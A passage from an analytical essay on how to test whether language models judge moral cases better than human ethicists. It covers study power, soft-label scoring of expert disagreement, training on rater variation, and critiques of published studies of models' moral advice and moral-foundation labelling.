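| Ten pairs, each with its own 200 cases | 20 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 76% |
| Four groups of five, each with its own 200 cases | 20 | 800 | 4,000 | 83% |

Giving the original five ethicists five times as many cases hardly helps. Significant results from a study that small also tend to be exaggerated, as Card and colleagues describe for underpowered experiments in general. With five ethicists and 200 cases, the measured lead would have to be about 6 points to reach significance, so a significant result would usually overstate a true lead of 4 points by at least half.

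Four groups of five do best because they cover more cases than one large panel while still giving a good measure of how often ethicists agree. Five ethicists form ten pairs on each case, while two form only one. Steen and Markert similarly assigned separate groups of judges to separate blocks of documents.

A reasonable plan is therefore to recruit 20 ethicists at random from a defined population, such as the members of a professional association, and assign them at random to four groups of five. Each group gets its own random sample of 200 cases, which each member judges in a different random order. At three minutes per case, this takes each ethicist ten hours. The evaluator specifies the test before collecting any verdicts and analyses the results with a mixed-effects model. Certifying accuracy without an answer key, or comparing the model with several ethicists' pooled verdict, would need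 a separate calculation.

The 83% depends on guesses, so the evaluator should run a pilot study and recalculate. Card and colleagues recommend calculating power by simulation, which means generating many artificial data sets under the assumed lead and variation, running the planned test on each, and counting how often it detects the lead. The plan has about 98% power if the model's lead varies between ethicists by 3 points instead of 5, but only about 51% if it varies by 8.

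The size of the lead matters even more. If the true lead is 2 points, the plan would detect it only about 31% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 75 ethicists in 15 groups, who would judge 3,000 cases and give 15,000 verdicts in total.

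## What changes when the split among experts is treated as the answer?

The comparisons so far score the verdict a model gives on each case. An evaluator can instead ask the model how ethicists divide. If 70% of them would condemn the nurse's silence and 30% would permit it, those percentages become the answer key. Machine learning researchers call this kind of key a soft label, and a key that gives only the most common verdict a hard label. Under a soft label, a model that puts nearly all its probability on one verdict in a contested case loses points even when most ethicists agree with that verdict.

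### Scoring a predicted split

Let q be the share of ethicists who give a verdict and p the share that the model predicts. The three usual scores each add up one term per verdict, and lower is better:

- cross-entropy = −Σ q × log₂ p
- Jensen–Shannon divergence = ½ Σ q × log₂(q ÷ m) + ½ Σ p × log₂(p ÷ m), where m is halfway between p and q
- Manhattan distance = Σ |p − q|

The table applies them to three models that judge the nurse's case, where the true split is 70–30. We assume that each model, when asked for a verdict, answers "impermissible" as often as its prediction implies, because language models usually choose their words partly at random.

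| Model | Predicted share for "impermissible" | Gives the majority verdict | Cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 95% | 95% of the time | 1.35 | 0.085 | 0.50 |
| Calibrated | 70% | 70% of the time | 0.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Undecided | 45% | 45% of the time | 1.07 | 0.047 | 0.50 |

The confident model scores higher than the calibrated one on accuracy, though they would tie if each always gave the verdict it considered more likely. Cross-entropy ranks the calibrated model higher. It even ranks the undecided model above the confident one, although the undecided model leans toward the wrong verdict.

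Nearly all of the confident model's cross-entropy comes from the 5% it assigned to a view that 30% of ethicists hold, which contributes 0.3 × 4.32 = 1.30. Assigning 0% to a view that anyone holds makes the cross-entropy infinite, so a language model that gives the same verdict on every run would fail outright unless the evaluator sets a minimum for p.

Cross-entropy also never reaches zero on a divided case. The best possible score on a 70–30 split is its entropy, 0.88, which the calibrated model achieves. Subtracting that entropy leaves the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for the calibrated model and 0.47 for the confident one. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids infinite scores because it always lies between 0 and 1. Nie and colleagues used its square root in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020). The paper introduced ChaosNLI,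 a dataset in which 100 people judged how each of about 3,100 pairs of sentences relate. Manhattan distance is the easiest to interpret, and it treats being 25 points too high and 25 points too low as equally bad.

A model that predicts roughly 50–50 everywhere does well on contested cases under all three scores, even though its predictions carry no information about those cases. *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) describes this weakness for Manhattan distance and cross-entropy, and therefore also checks whether the model is least certain on the items that divide people most. For moral cases this second check may be more useful, because it tests whether the model can identify which questions are controversial.

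### Five raters give a noisy split

Nobody observes the true split among ethicists, only the split within a panel, which varies a lot from one panel to the next. A panel of five can't even divide 70–30. If 70% of all ethicists would condemn the nurse's silence, a random panel of five would condemn it unanimously about 17% of the time, and a majority of the panel would permit it about 16% of the time.

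A model that knows the true split still looks wrong when an evaluator scores it against such a panel. Its expected squared error, added over both verdicts, is

2 × 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ n

for a panel of n. The table also gives the average distance between the panel's split and the true one.

| Ethicists per case | Average distance from the true 70% | Squared error of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 points | 0.140 |
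| 5 | 17 points | 0.084 |
| 10 | 11 points | 0.042 |
| 20 | 8 points | 0.021 |
| 100 | 4 points | 0.004 |

The confident model's squared error is 0.125 when measured against the true split. When measured against the split among five ethicists, its error averages 0.209 and the perfect model's averages 0.084. This ranks the two models correctly, but the perfect model appears to have substantial error.

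Mimori, Sasada and colleagues (2020), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration*, derive a correction for this. They wanted to score predictions about medical images on which doctors disagree, often with only a few doctors per image. For each case, the evaluator subtracts

Σ s × (1 − s) ÷ (n − 1)

where s is the observed share for each verdict. When five ethicists split 4–1, this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 4, or 0.08. A model that predicted 70% has an observed squared error of 0.02 on that case, so its corrected error is −0.06. A negative error makes no sense for one case, but over many cases the corrected errors average out to the true value. In the running example the correction averages 0.06 per case. It needs at least two raters per case, because a single verdict carries no information about spread. Mimori and colleagues tested it on simulated cases with a perfect predictor, and the corrected error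 stayed much closer to zero than the uncorrected one, even with two raters.

Small panels affect the other scores in different ways. Cross-entropy needs no correction on average, because it weights fixed penalties by the observed shares, which are right on average. KL divergence does need a correction, because five ethicists tend to look more united than the population they come from. The entropy of their answers averages 0.71 instead of 0.88, so a perfect model's KL divergence averages 0.17 instead of 0. A perfect model's Jensen–Shannon divergence against a five-person panel averages 0.050, slightly worse than the undecided model's score against the true split.

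Manhattan distance can score a wrong prediction better than the correct one. If the true split among ethicists is 70% to 30%, a model that predicts 70% has an average distance of 0.346 from random panels of five, while a model that predicts 80% averages 0.334. This happens because the average distance is smallest when the prediction equals the median panel split, which is 80% here. An evaluator with small panels should therefore use squared error or cross-entropy to choose between models.

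Another remedy is to smooth the observed split before using it. Adding half a vote to each verdict turns a unanimous vote of five experts into a 92–8 split, which allows for dissenting experts who happened not to be on the panel. Inoshita's correction for ceilings uses the same principle but estimates the amount of smoothing from the whole dataset.

Evaluators can also ask each rater for probabilities. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022), people who labelled images reported how likely they thought each label was, and models trained on these answers did well with far fewer labellers. This may work less well for ethics, where a 50–50 split can mean either that every ethicist is unsure or that two camps are each certain. Individual probabilities help to tell these apart, but if a panel's five members all come from one camp, they will all report certainty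 and their answers won't show that the other camp disagrees.

### Training on disagreement

The simplest way to teach a model about disagreement is to replace the hard labels in its training data with soft ones. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained a small language model on 2,179 of the ChaosNLI sentence pairs with each kind of label. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence between the model's predictions and human opinion from 0.226 to 0.136, and raised the correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement from 0.49 to 0.64. Accuracy against the majority verdict hardly changed (76.9% and 77.8%), so an evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have missed the improvement.

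Kohli also tried label smoothing, which needs no information beyond the hard labels because it adds the same amount of uncertainty to each one. It lowered the KL divergence to 0.175 at best but left the correlation between 0.45 and 0.49. Smoothing every label equally gives the model no information about which cases are more uncertain.

How many raters the training data needs depends on what the model should learn. Kohli repeated the experiment with 990 chatbot conversations, each judged safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. Three raters per conversation gave 90% of the possible improvement in KL divergence but only 62% of the improvement in spotting divisive conversations. Twenty raters gave 97% and 90%, respectively. Three ethicists per case might then be enough to teach a model roughly how ethicists split on average, but far too few for it to learn which cases divide them.

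A trainer doesn't have to compute the shares. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports that training on individual raters' labels, drawn at random, matches training on soft labels, while training on majority votes is substantially worse. *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* compares 14 methods on six datasets and finds that soft labels and separate raters' labels did best, ahead of more elaborate training objectives.

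#### One output per rater

Soft labels record how many people held each view but not who held it. Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, keep that information by giving a model a separate output for each rater. The outputs share the part of the model that processes the text, so each benefits from every example, but each output is trained only on its own rater's verdicts. For a new text, the model predicts each rater's verdict, and the evaluator can take the majority or count how many raters are predicted to give each verdict.

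The researchers tested this on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The majority vote among the predicted verdicts matched the real majority better than a model trained directly on majority verdicts, with an F1 of 59.5 against 57.3. Training 18 separate models did worse than either (53.5), because some raters had labelled too few posts. The variance among the predicted verdicts also tracked real disagreement more closely than standard measures of a model's uncertainty. Results on emotions were less clear. The method beat majority training on two of six emotions, or four of six after the researchers dropped raters with fewer than 1,000 labels, and most differences were within the variation between runs.

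Few ethicists will judge 1,000 cases for one study, but grouping the ethicists would ease the problem. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) clusters raters who tend to agree and models each cluster, which worked better than either training on the majority vote or giving each rater a separate output. Clusters of ethicists might correspond to schools of thought, though the PhilPapers data suggest the clusters would differ by topic.

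#### Choosing whose views count

Developers still have to decide what to do with a predicted split. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon and colleagues argue that developers should decide openly whose views a model follows. Their system first learns to predict each rater's answers from the text, the rater's past answers and the groups the rater belongs to. The developer then specifies a jury, such as six conservatives and six liberals. The system draws many juries with that makeup, predicts how each member would answer, and returns the median jury's decision along with the share of juries that would decide differently.

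The data were 107,620 online comments, each rated for toxicity by five of 17,280 people, who disagreed 35.9% of the time on whether a comment was toxic. The same approach would let an evaluator estimate how six consequentialists and six deontologists would judge the nurse. The evaluator would need records of each ethicist's school, and would make the moral choice by choosing the make-up of the jury instead of the verdict. Gordon and colleagues note that the median protects against errors about a few jurors but does less against errors that affect most of them.

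#### The Learning With Disagreements contests

Researchers compare these methods in the Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) contests, held in 2021, 2023 and 2025. The 2023 contest was the closest to moral judgment, with data on hate speech, misogyny and offensive language. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest contest, in which 15 teams submitted predictions about irony, sarcasm, paraphrases, and whether one sentence follows from another. Teams could predict the split among raters on each item, each individual rater's answer, or both.

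The organisers replaced the cross-entropy of earlier contests with Manhattan distance for categories and Wasserstein distance for scales, because Rizzi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that cross-entropy behaves counterintuitively. Wasserstein distance is the share of ratings that would have to move, multiplied by how far they would move. On a scale of "fine", "questionable", "wrong" and "very wrong", misplacing 20% of ratings by one step gives a distance of 0.2, and misplacing them by two steps gives 0.4.

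| Task | Score (lower is better) | Winning team overall | Same common answer for every item | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irony, split | Manhattan distance | 0.422 | 0.518 | 0.687 |
| Irony, each rater's answer | Error rate | 28.9% | 31.6% | 49.9% |
| Sarcasm on a six-point scale, split | Wasserstein distance | 0.746 | 1.170 | 1.543 |

The overall winner, Opt-ICL, gave a large language model examples of each rater's earlier answers and asked it to predict that person's next one. These examples produced large gains, while adding the rater's age or gender made almost no difference. The three best teams all predicted individual raters first and then counted the predictions to get a split. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the runners-up did this.

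Predicting individuals was still hard. On irony, only Opt-ICL did significantly better than always guessing the more common answer. Every rater in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the contest didn't show whether a system can predict new raters. A claim about ethicists in general would require evidence that it can.

The irony scores also contain a lot of panel noise, since each exchange had only about five raters. Even a perfect model would average a Manhattan distance of 0.35 if every true split were 70–30, and 0.24 if every one were 90–10. The winner's 0.422 may be closer to the best possible score than to a middling one. The PromotionGo team, which trained its system to minimise Manhattan distance directly, tied with Opt-ICL on this task. Some of its success could come from the way this metric favours lopsided predictions.

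### How a copy can outdo the judge

A model trained on noisy judges' ratings can be more accurate than the judges. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used data from 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 patients as more psychotic or more neurotic from 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, he fitted a linear formula that predicted the psychologist's own ratings from the 11 scores. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to fit the formulas, yet 86% of them matched the diagnoses better than the psychologist whose ratings they were fitted to. When he fitted each formula on only a tenth of the patients and tested it on the rest, 72% were more accurate than the psychologist.

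An equation he took from earlier work shows where the gain comes from:

formula's accuracy = G × E

psychologist's accuracy = G × E × S + a term for insights the formula misses

Accuracy here means correlation with the diagnoses. E is the accuracy of the best possible linear formula (0.46), G is how closely the psychologist's formula resembles that best one (0.68 on average), and S is how closely the psychologist follows their own formula (0.77). The psychologist's formula has an accuracy of 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. Inconsistency lowers the psychologist's own accuracy to 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, and insights that the formula misses add back about 0.05. The formula is more accurate than the psychologist when inconsistency lowers the psychologist's accuracy by more than those insights raise it.

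Copying doesn't improve G. If a psychologist gives one of the scores too much weight, the formula will too. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about what a piece of information is worth, a simulation of them will share it too.

Suppose something misleads every ethicist on 10% of cases, and each also slips at random on 20% of all cases. Each ethicist is then right 74% of the time, and a model that copies their judgment without the slips is right 90% of the time. The model is much more accurate overall, but it gets every misleading case wrong, while each ethicist gets a fifth of them right by accident.

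Goldberg's study offers less support for the claim that a model can beat a panel. The average of all 29 psychologists had an accuracy of 0.35, better than the typical formula, and a formula fitted to that average scored 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the noise, so the fitted formula had little left to remove. A language model that has learned from many people's moral writing is more like the formula fitted to the average. It would probably do better than most single ethicists and about as well as a large group of them.

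Later work also casts doubt on how much of the gain comes from the judge. Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that even linear formulas with random weights did better than real judges, as long as someone had coded each piece of information to point in the right direction. Consistency seems to have mattered more than the judge's particular policy. Dawes's later review, *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports that properly fitted formulas beat clinical intuition across many studies of predicting numerical outcomes from numerical information. Those studies had outcomes to check against. In ethics, deciding which way a fact points is already part of the moral judgment, as when someone must decide whether the nurse's loyalty counts for or against keeping quiet.

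### Do language models reproduce the spread of moral views?

The most direct evidence comes from Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The dilemmas had an average of 32 readers' judgments each. They had an AI model rewrite the dilemmas to make recall of the original threads less likely. They asked each of ten language models about every dilemma once for each human judgment it had received, and compared the models' share of "acceptable" answers with the readers' share.

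The best single models, from OpenAI, differed from the split among people by 23 to 25 percentage points on average. Mixing the answers of all the models reduced the gap to 22 points. The models came close to people where people agreed, but OpenAI's models were about 34 points off on the most divided dilemmas. This was usually because they kept giving the same verdict, most often "acceptable".

An average error of 25 points is a poor result. Russo and colleagues' dilemmas are spread evenly from near-even splits to near-unanimity, so a model that always gave the majority verdict, or one that always answered 50–50, would also be off by about 25 points. On the most divided dilemmas, always giving the majority verdict would produce an error of about 45 points, and always answering 50–50 would produce an error of about 5. OpenAI's models were off by 34 points on those dilemmas, which is closer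 to the result of always giving the majority verdict.

The models also drew on a narrower range of values than people did when explaining their judgments. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in both sets of explanations into 60 types. The ten most common types in each set made up 81.6% of the models' mentions and 35.2% of people's. Nine types were in both top tens, so the models mostly appealed to familiar values and left out rarer ones.

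Prompting can add much of the missing spread. When Russo and colleagues gave the models a different set of values for each answer, drawn from values people mention on the topic, the average error fell from 22 points to 8. With about 32 judgments on each side, sampling noise alone would produce an error of roughly 8 points. On the most divided dilemmas the error fell from 31 points to 5, though predicting an exactly even split would have done as well. The values came from the same forum users' explanations, so the method may work less well for other groups, including ethicists.

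Other studies report similar results. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes Takemoto's research on the Moral Machine dilemmas, in which a self-driving car must hit one group of people or another. Larger models' choices matched the public's average preferences but followed them almost without exception, whereas people's preferences were a matter of degree. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports that four models gave a different verdict on only 4 to 13% of repeated judgments. If every case were alike and had two possible verdicts, that would correspond to splits between 98–2 and 93–7. Retelling the same dilemma from another person's point of view changed 24% of verdicts. The models' answers therefore vary more with how a dilemma is told than with the range of views people hold.

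These studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and the leading models of late 2026 may behave differently. Newer work still finds at least a difference in how people and models reason. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), people assessing excuses for neglecting a duty most often called the excuse irrelevant (38%), while frontier models most often called something in the situation morally wrong (57%).

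Uniform verdicts are a problem when someone uses a model in place of a group, or treats the frequency of its answers as an estimate of opinion, but not in every use. A single ethicist also gives one verdict on a case, and we would worry if it changed from day to day. A model that always condemns the nurse's silence might still answer "about 70%" if asked how many ethicists would condemn it. Russo and colleagues asked only for the models' own judgments, so their results give little evidence about how well the models could forecast other people's.

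### Forecasting ethicists and judging better

When the answer key is the split among experts, a model "beats the experts" if it predicts expert opinion better than they do. A fair test has to ask the ethicists for predictions too, because comparing a model's percentages with an ethicist's plain verdict makes almost any model look good. In the running example, if we treat each ethicist's verdict as a forecast that 100% of colleagues agree and score it against the other four, the average squared error is 0.38. Predicting 50–50 on every case, without reading any of them, gets a lower error of 0.28.

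A model that won a fair contest would predict the profession's opinions better than its members do. A hospital could use such a model to send cases with predicted disagreement to its ethics committee, much as Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues suggest passing divisive posts to human moderators. But a model could predict opinions perfectly without having moral views of its own. For example, it could predict exactly how many philosophers would refuse to push the man off the footbridge without judging whether pushing him is wrong.

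The gap is smallest for people who think there is no moral fact beyond what ethicists conclude on reflection, but even they need a forecast of reflective opinion. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's rescue problem, the wording decided which option most philosophers chose. The best forecaster of questionnaire answers predicts the majority for each wording, and at least one of those majorities is a bad guide to what philosophers would conclude after comparing the two wordings.

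If there are correct answers, scoring against the split can favour the worse judge. Suppose silence is impermissible, each ethicist has an independent 70% chance of seeing this, and the other 30% are slips. A good judge who knew how the ethicists err and saw a large panel split 70–30 would be almost certain that silence is impermissible. The confident model, at 95%, is closer to that than the calibrated model at 70%, although it did worse on all three scores. If the ethicists instead share an error that makes the majority wrong, both models favour the wrong answer, and the confident one is further from the truth. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) makes the point that, in general, we can't tell from labels with errors whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right, and that adding cases, averaging the raters or taking a majority vote doesn't remove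 the bias.

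## What do the published claims of better-than-human moral judgment establish?

Several published studies conclude that language models match or surpass people, sometimes including ethicists, on moral questions. In most of these studies, readers judge which of two written answers is better. Others test whether models recognise moral language in a text or list the same considerations as a philosopher. None scores both the models and the people against correct answers, or scores a model and a benchmark panel of ethicists against a second panel. Most of the models date from between 2023 and the first half of 2026, and there seems to be no published comparison yet between ethicists and the leading models of late 2026.

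### When readers prefer the model's answer

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages about why an act was or was not wrong. A university student had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other, but the readers didn't know that a computer had written any of them. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* advice column The Ethicist. Their study had 900 readers and 50 dilemmas, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, also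 used Appiah's column, and had academics and clergy judge some of the comparisons.

| Study | Model | Human answers | Who judged, without knowing the source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | The best of 68 students' answers on each of 10 acts | 286 US adults | GPT-4 ahead on 7 of 10 qualities |
| Dillion and colleagues | GPT-4o | Appiah on 50 dilemmas | 900 readers | GPT-4o rated slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct |
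| Meincke and colleagues, pilot | GPT-4 | Appiah on 20 dilemmas | 11 academics and clergy | 55.5% of choices for GPT-4 |
| Meincke and colleagues, pilot | GPT-4 | Appiah on 20 dilemmas | Online participants | 59.6% of choices for GPT-4 |
| Meincke and colleagues, main study | GPT-4 | Appiah on 20 dilemmas | 212 online participants | 53.7% of choices for GPT-4 |

GPT-4's lead over the students was smaller than the published effect size suggests. For each quality, a reader's score was the number of pairs in which they preferred the student's passage minus the number in which they preferred GPT-4's. The average score for which passage they agreed with more was −2.1. If nobody had answered "no preference", that would mean siding with GPT-4 on about six pairs and with the student on about four. Aharoni and colleagues report a large effect for overall quality (r = −0.64), but this statistic measures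 how consistently readers leaned towards GPT-4, so it could be large even if they all leaned only slightly. The study also reports a reliability of 0.82, which shows that the ten questions about quality gave similar results, not how far the readers agreed with one another.

The acts were a poor test of who judges better. Five were moral transgressions, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and five were breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Hardly anyone disputes that the robbery is wrong, so on that pair readers were comparing two explanations of the same verdict. The statistical test also treats the ten pairs as fixed, so it supports a conclusion about how other Americans would rate these passages but gives little evidence about other acts or other students.

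Writing style may explain part of the preference. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters and the students' averaged 324. When the researchers later revealed that one passage in each pair came from a computer, 80% of readers identified it correctly more than half the time. About 70% said that word choice differed, and about 70% mentioned length. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's apparent superiority to style. *A moral Turing test*, which used GPT-3.5, found that length, typos and first-person pronouns affected how much people agreed with a justification. Its readers had no overall preference for human answers, and they favoured the model's in especially difficult moral scenarios.

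The comparison favoured the students in one respect, because the researchers picked the best student answer for each act but used GPT-4's first answer. It is therefore fair to conclude that readers found GPT-4's short moral explanations at least as good as those of able undergraduates.

Dillion and colleagues' title accurately describes the expertise as "perceived". Their earlier preprint made a stronger claim, quoted in Scientific American, that language models had "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning". Maximilian Maier, who worked with Cheung on omission bias in models, objected in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that people may rate a model's advice above an ethicist's even if the model's advice is no sounder.

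### One ethicist and eleven expert judges

In both comparisons with The Ethicist, the benchmark panel has only one member, Appiah. A sample of 900 readers gives a precise estimate of how GPT-4o's advice compares with Appiah's, but no information about how it compares with other ethicists'. Appiah may be unusually good at giving moral advice, or his writing may suit newspaper readers better than most philosophers' writing does. Meincke and colleagues cite earlier work in which readers preferred ChatGPT's advice to that of several professional columnists. This makes it less likely that the result depends on one writer, but advice columnists are generally not ethicists.

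They also point out that GPT-4o's training data may overlap with the columns that Dillion and colleagues used. Their own 20 dilemmas all appeared after GPT-4's release in March 2023. To reduce differences in style, they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as an example.

Their expert panel is the closest any of these studies comes to having ethicists judge a model's advice. They recruited 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, and 17 of the 18 responded. Six rated single pieces of advice for usefulness, and 11 chose between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's. The 11 chose GPT-4's 55.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of choosing GPT-4's advice is 0.51 to 3.00, or 34% to 75% of choices. The data are therefore consistent with experts preferring Appiah's advice by about two to one or GPT-4's by three to one.

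A non-significant difference among 11 people can't establish that experts value the two kinds of advice equally, although Meincke and colleagues say the pilot does. In a non-inferiority test with a margin of 10 percentage points, the whole interval would have to lie above 40%.

The usefulness ratings are more informative. Across all participants, GPT-4's advice scored 0.11 points higher than Appiah's on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.26 points lower to 0.48 points higher. This result would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of 0.3 points. But experts supplied only 110 of the pilot's 890 usable responses, and business students and online participants supplied the rest. The ratings support the claim that a mixed group of readers found GPT-4's advice about as useful as Appiah's.

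The main study had more participants and found a smaller preference for GPT-4's advice. Participants who didn't know the source chose it 53.7% of the time, compared with 59.6% in the pilot's online group. The difference in usefulness ratings was not significant (p = 0.08). When the source was visible, the share choosing GPT-4 fell to 46.8%. On four dilemmas, participants who saw the advice were less inclined to choose the AI than those who had only read the question. In those cases, Appiah had said clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

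Appiah's explanation, as Terwiesch recounts it in Knowledge at Wharton, is that the model writes persuasively and has found a "cultural average". If so, readers may prefer its advice partly because it is close to what most of them already think. Their preference doesn't show whether that common view is right.

### Familiar and unfamiliar cases

Kilov and colleagues asked lay assessors more specific questions about six models from 2024 and early 2025. For each case, the models and people had to identify the morally relevant features, weight them, explain why each matters, reach a conclusion, and say what further information they would want. The assessors then saw two sets of answers and chose the better one on each of these five tasks.

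The first experiment used 12 vignettes from published research and 590 assessors. No model did significantly worse than lay people on any task, and four did better at identifying the relevant features. The second experiment used 586 assessors and 12 new vignettes, which had less morally loaded language and irrelevant details left in. The table converts the published estimates for identifying features into the share of comparisons that each model would win against the lay answer.

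| Model | Published vignettes | New vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| GPT-o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The "striking reversal" in the abstract therefore applies to some models and some tasks. On the new vignettes, three of the six models were significantly worse than lay people at identifying features, and two of those three were also worse at weighting them. Models and lay people did not differ significantly in explaining why features matter or in reaching conclusions. Gemini 1.5 Flash still did better than lay people at asking for missing information.

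Even the shortfall in identifying features is less certain than the paper suggests. With five comparisons from each of 586 assessors, the percentages in the table should have a standard error of about 2.4 points, but the published p-values imply no more than about 1.8. At 2.4 points, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still be clearly behind lay people, but Gemini 1.5 Flash's shortfall would be barely significant and DeepSeek V3's would not be significant. The paper also mentions no correction for testing six models on five tasks.

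The human answers were also better than typical ones, because the researchers chose the best of the four to six lay responses that each vignette had in the first experiment. They again used each model's first answer. To win, a model therefore had to beat a good lay answer, so a model that lost may still be better than the average lay person.

Assessors often disagreed about which answer was better. The paper reports that in the second experiment, about 73% of them chose the more popular answer in each comparison. With about nine assessors per comparison, even random choices would produce majorities of more than 60% on average. The published figures imply that two assessors agreed about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random.

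The most important result for claims about experts is that moral philosophers did not do significantly better than lay people on any task. Nine philosophers supplied the answers for the new vignettes, and the best answer was again chosen for each case. Philosophers may be no better at these tasks, the experiment may have been too small to show their advantage, or lay assessors may be unable to recognise better moral reasoning, as Michael Cholbi's credentials problem implies. If either of the last two explanations is right, a model's tie with the philosophers shows little about whether it has reached their level.

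Some models did worse on the new vignettes. Kilov and colleagues argue that ordinary vignettes are easier because their writers have already picked out the details that matter, used words such as "steal", and left out the weather and the brand names. The models may also have seen the published vignettes in training. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments also differed in other ways. GPT-4o had rewritten the new vignettes, and most assessors came from Britain instead of North America.

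### Recognising moral content in text

The largest study in this group, *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025), concerns recognising the moral values a text expresses, which is a different skill from moral judgment. It used about 260,000 labels that people had given to about 106,000 texts (tweets, Reddit comments and passages from news articles). The labels record whether a text expresses any of five "moral foundations", categories from moral psychology: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For example, "Respect your elders" expresses authority, and someone can recognise that without having any view on whether elders deserve respect.

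Three models from late 2024 and 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick) labelled the same texts. Skorski and Landowska report that the models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators by balanced accuracy. This is the average of how often an annotator says "yes" when a foundation is present and how often they say "no" when it is absent. The table covers the five foundations separately.

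| | Twitter | Reddit | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 23, trained | 6, trained | 654, crowd workers |
| Human labels per text | 3.8 | 3.4 | 1.3 |
| Prevalence-adjusted kappa | 0.52 to 0.71 | 0.64 to 0.83 | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| Average human balanced accuracy | 67 to 75% | 69 to 76% | 62 to 64% |
| Models' balanced accuracy | 76 to 90% | 72 to 91% | 72 to 89% |
| Top-quarter results, out of 15 | 10 | 13 | 15 |

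With two possible labels, a prevalence-adjusted kappa of 0.33 means that people gave the same label about 67% of the time, and 0.83 means about 92%. The higher values may partly reflect how rarely some foundations appear.

The researchers had no independent record of which foundations were present, so they estimated this with a version of the Dawid–Skene model, treating each language model in turn as one more annotator. The estimates used to score a language model therefore depend partly on that model's own labels. This matters less on Twitter and Reddit, where the language model adds one label to three or four human ones, than on the news texts, where it supplies more than two fifths of all the labels.

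The published error rates show what happens when the two disagree. On the news texts, DeepSeek-V3 missed 7.5% of the passages that expressed care and wrongly flagged 16.0% of the others. The average person missed 59.8% and wrongly flagged 15.2%. Suppose that DeepSeek-V3 says a passage expresses care and the only human annotator says it doesn't. The evidence then favours the model's answer by

(0.925 ÷ 0.160) × (0.598 ÷ 0.848) = 4.1 to 1

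before we allow for how common care is. If the two labels are swapped, the evidence again favours the model by about 4 to 1. The answer key will therefore usually side with the model against a lone annotator and count the disagreement as a human error.

These error rates come from the same calculation, so they can't independently justify that preference. If every text had one human label and one model label, the method could fit the data perfectly by assuming that the model is never wrong and treating every disagreement as human error. Only texts labelled by several people can provide evidence against this explanation, and they make up at most a third of the news texts. The models' best record, 15 out of 15 results in the top quarter, comes from the corpus with the weakest answer key. Even there, the smaller GPT-5 mini ranked slightly below the median on three of the five foundations.

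The Reddit rankings compare one model with only six people, so a percentile of 86 means second place out of seven. The main results also have no confidence intervals, which makes it unclear how many of these places would change with other coders.

The models did much less well against trained coders on the broader question of whether a text has any moral content. On Twitter, they ranked between the 42nd and 54th percentiles. On Reddit, Claude Sonnet 4 ranked at the 57th percentile and the other two models ranked at the 14th, which is last place.

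The models' main advantage is that they missed less of the moral content in the answer key, 19.4% on average compared with 52.7% for people. But they also wrongly flagged more of the texts without it, 16.1% compared with 10.1%. Balanced accuracy gives both error rates equal weight, however rare the content is. At these rates, if a foundation appears in fewer than about 15% of texts, the average person would make fewer mistakes in total than the average model.

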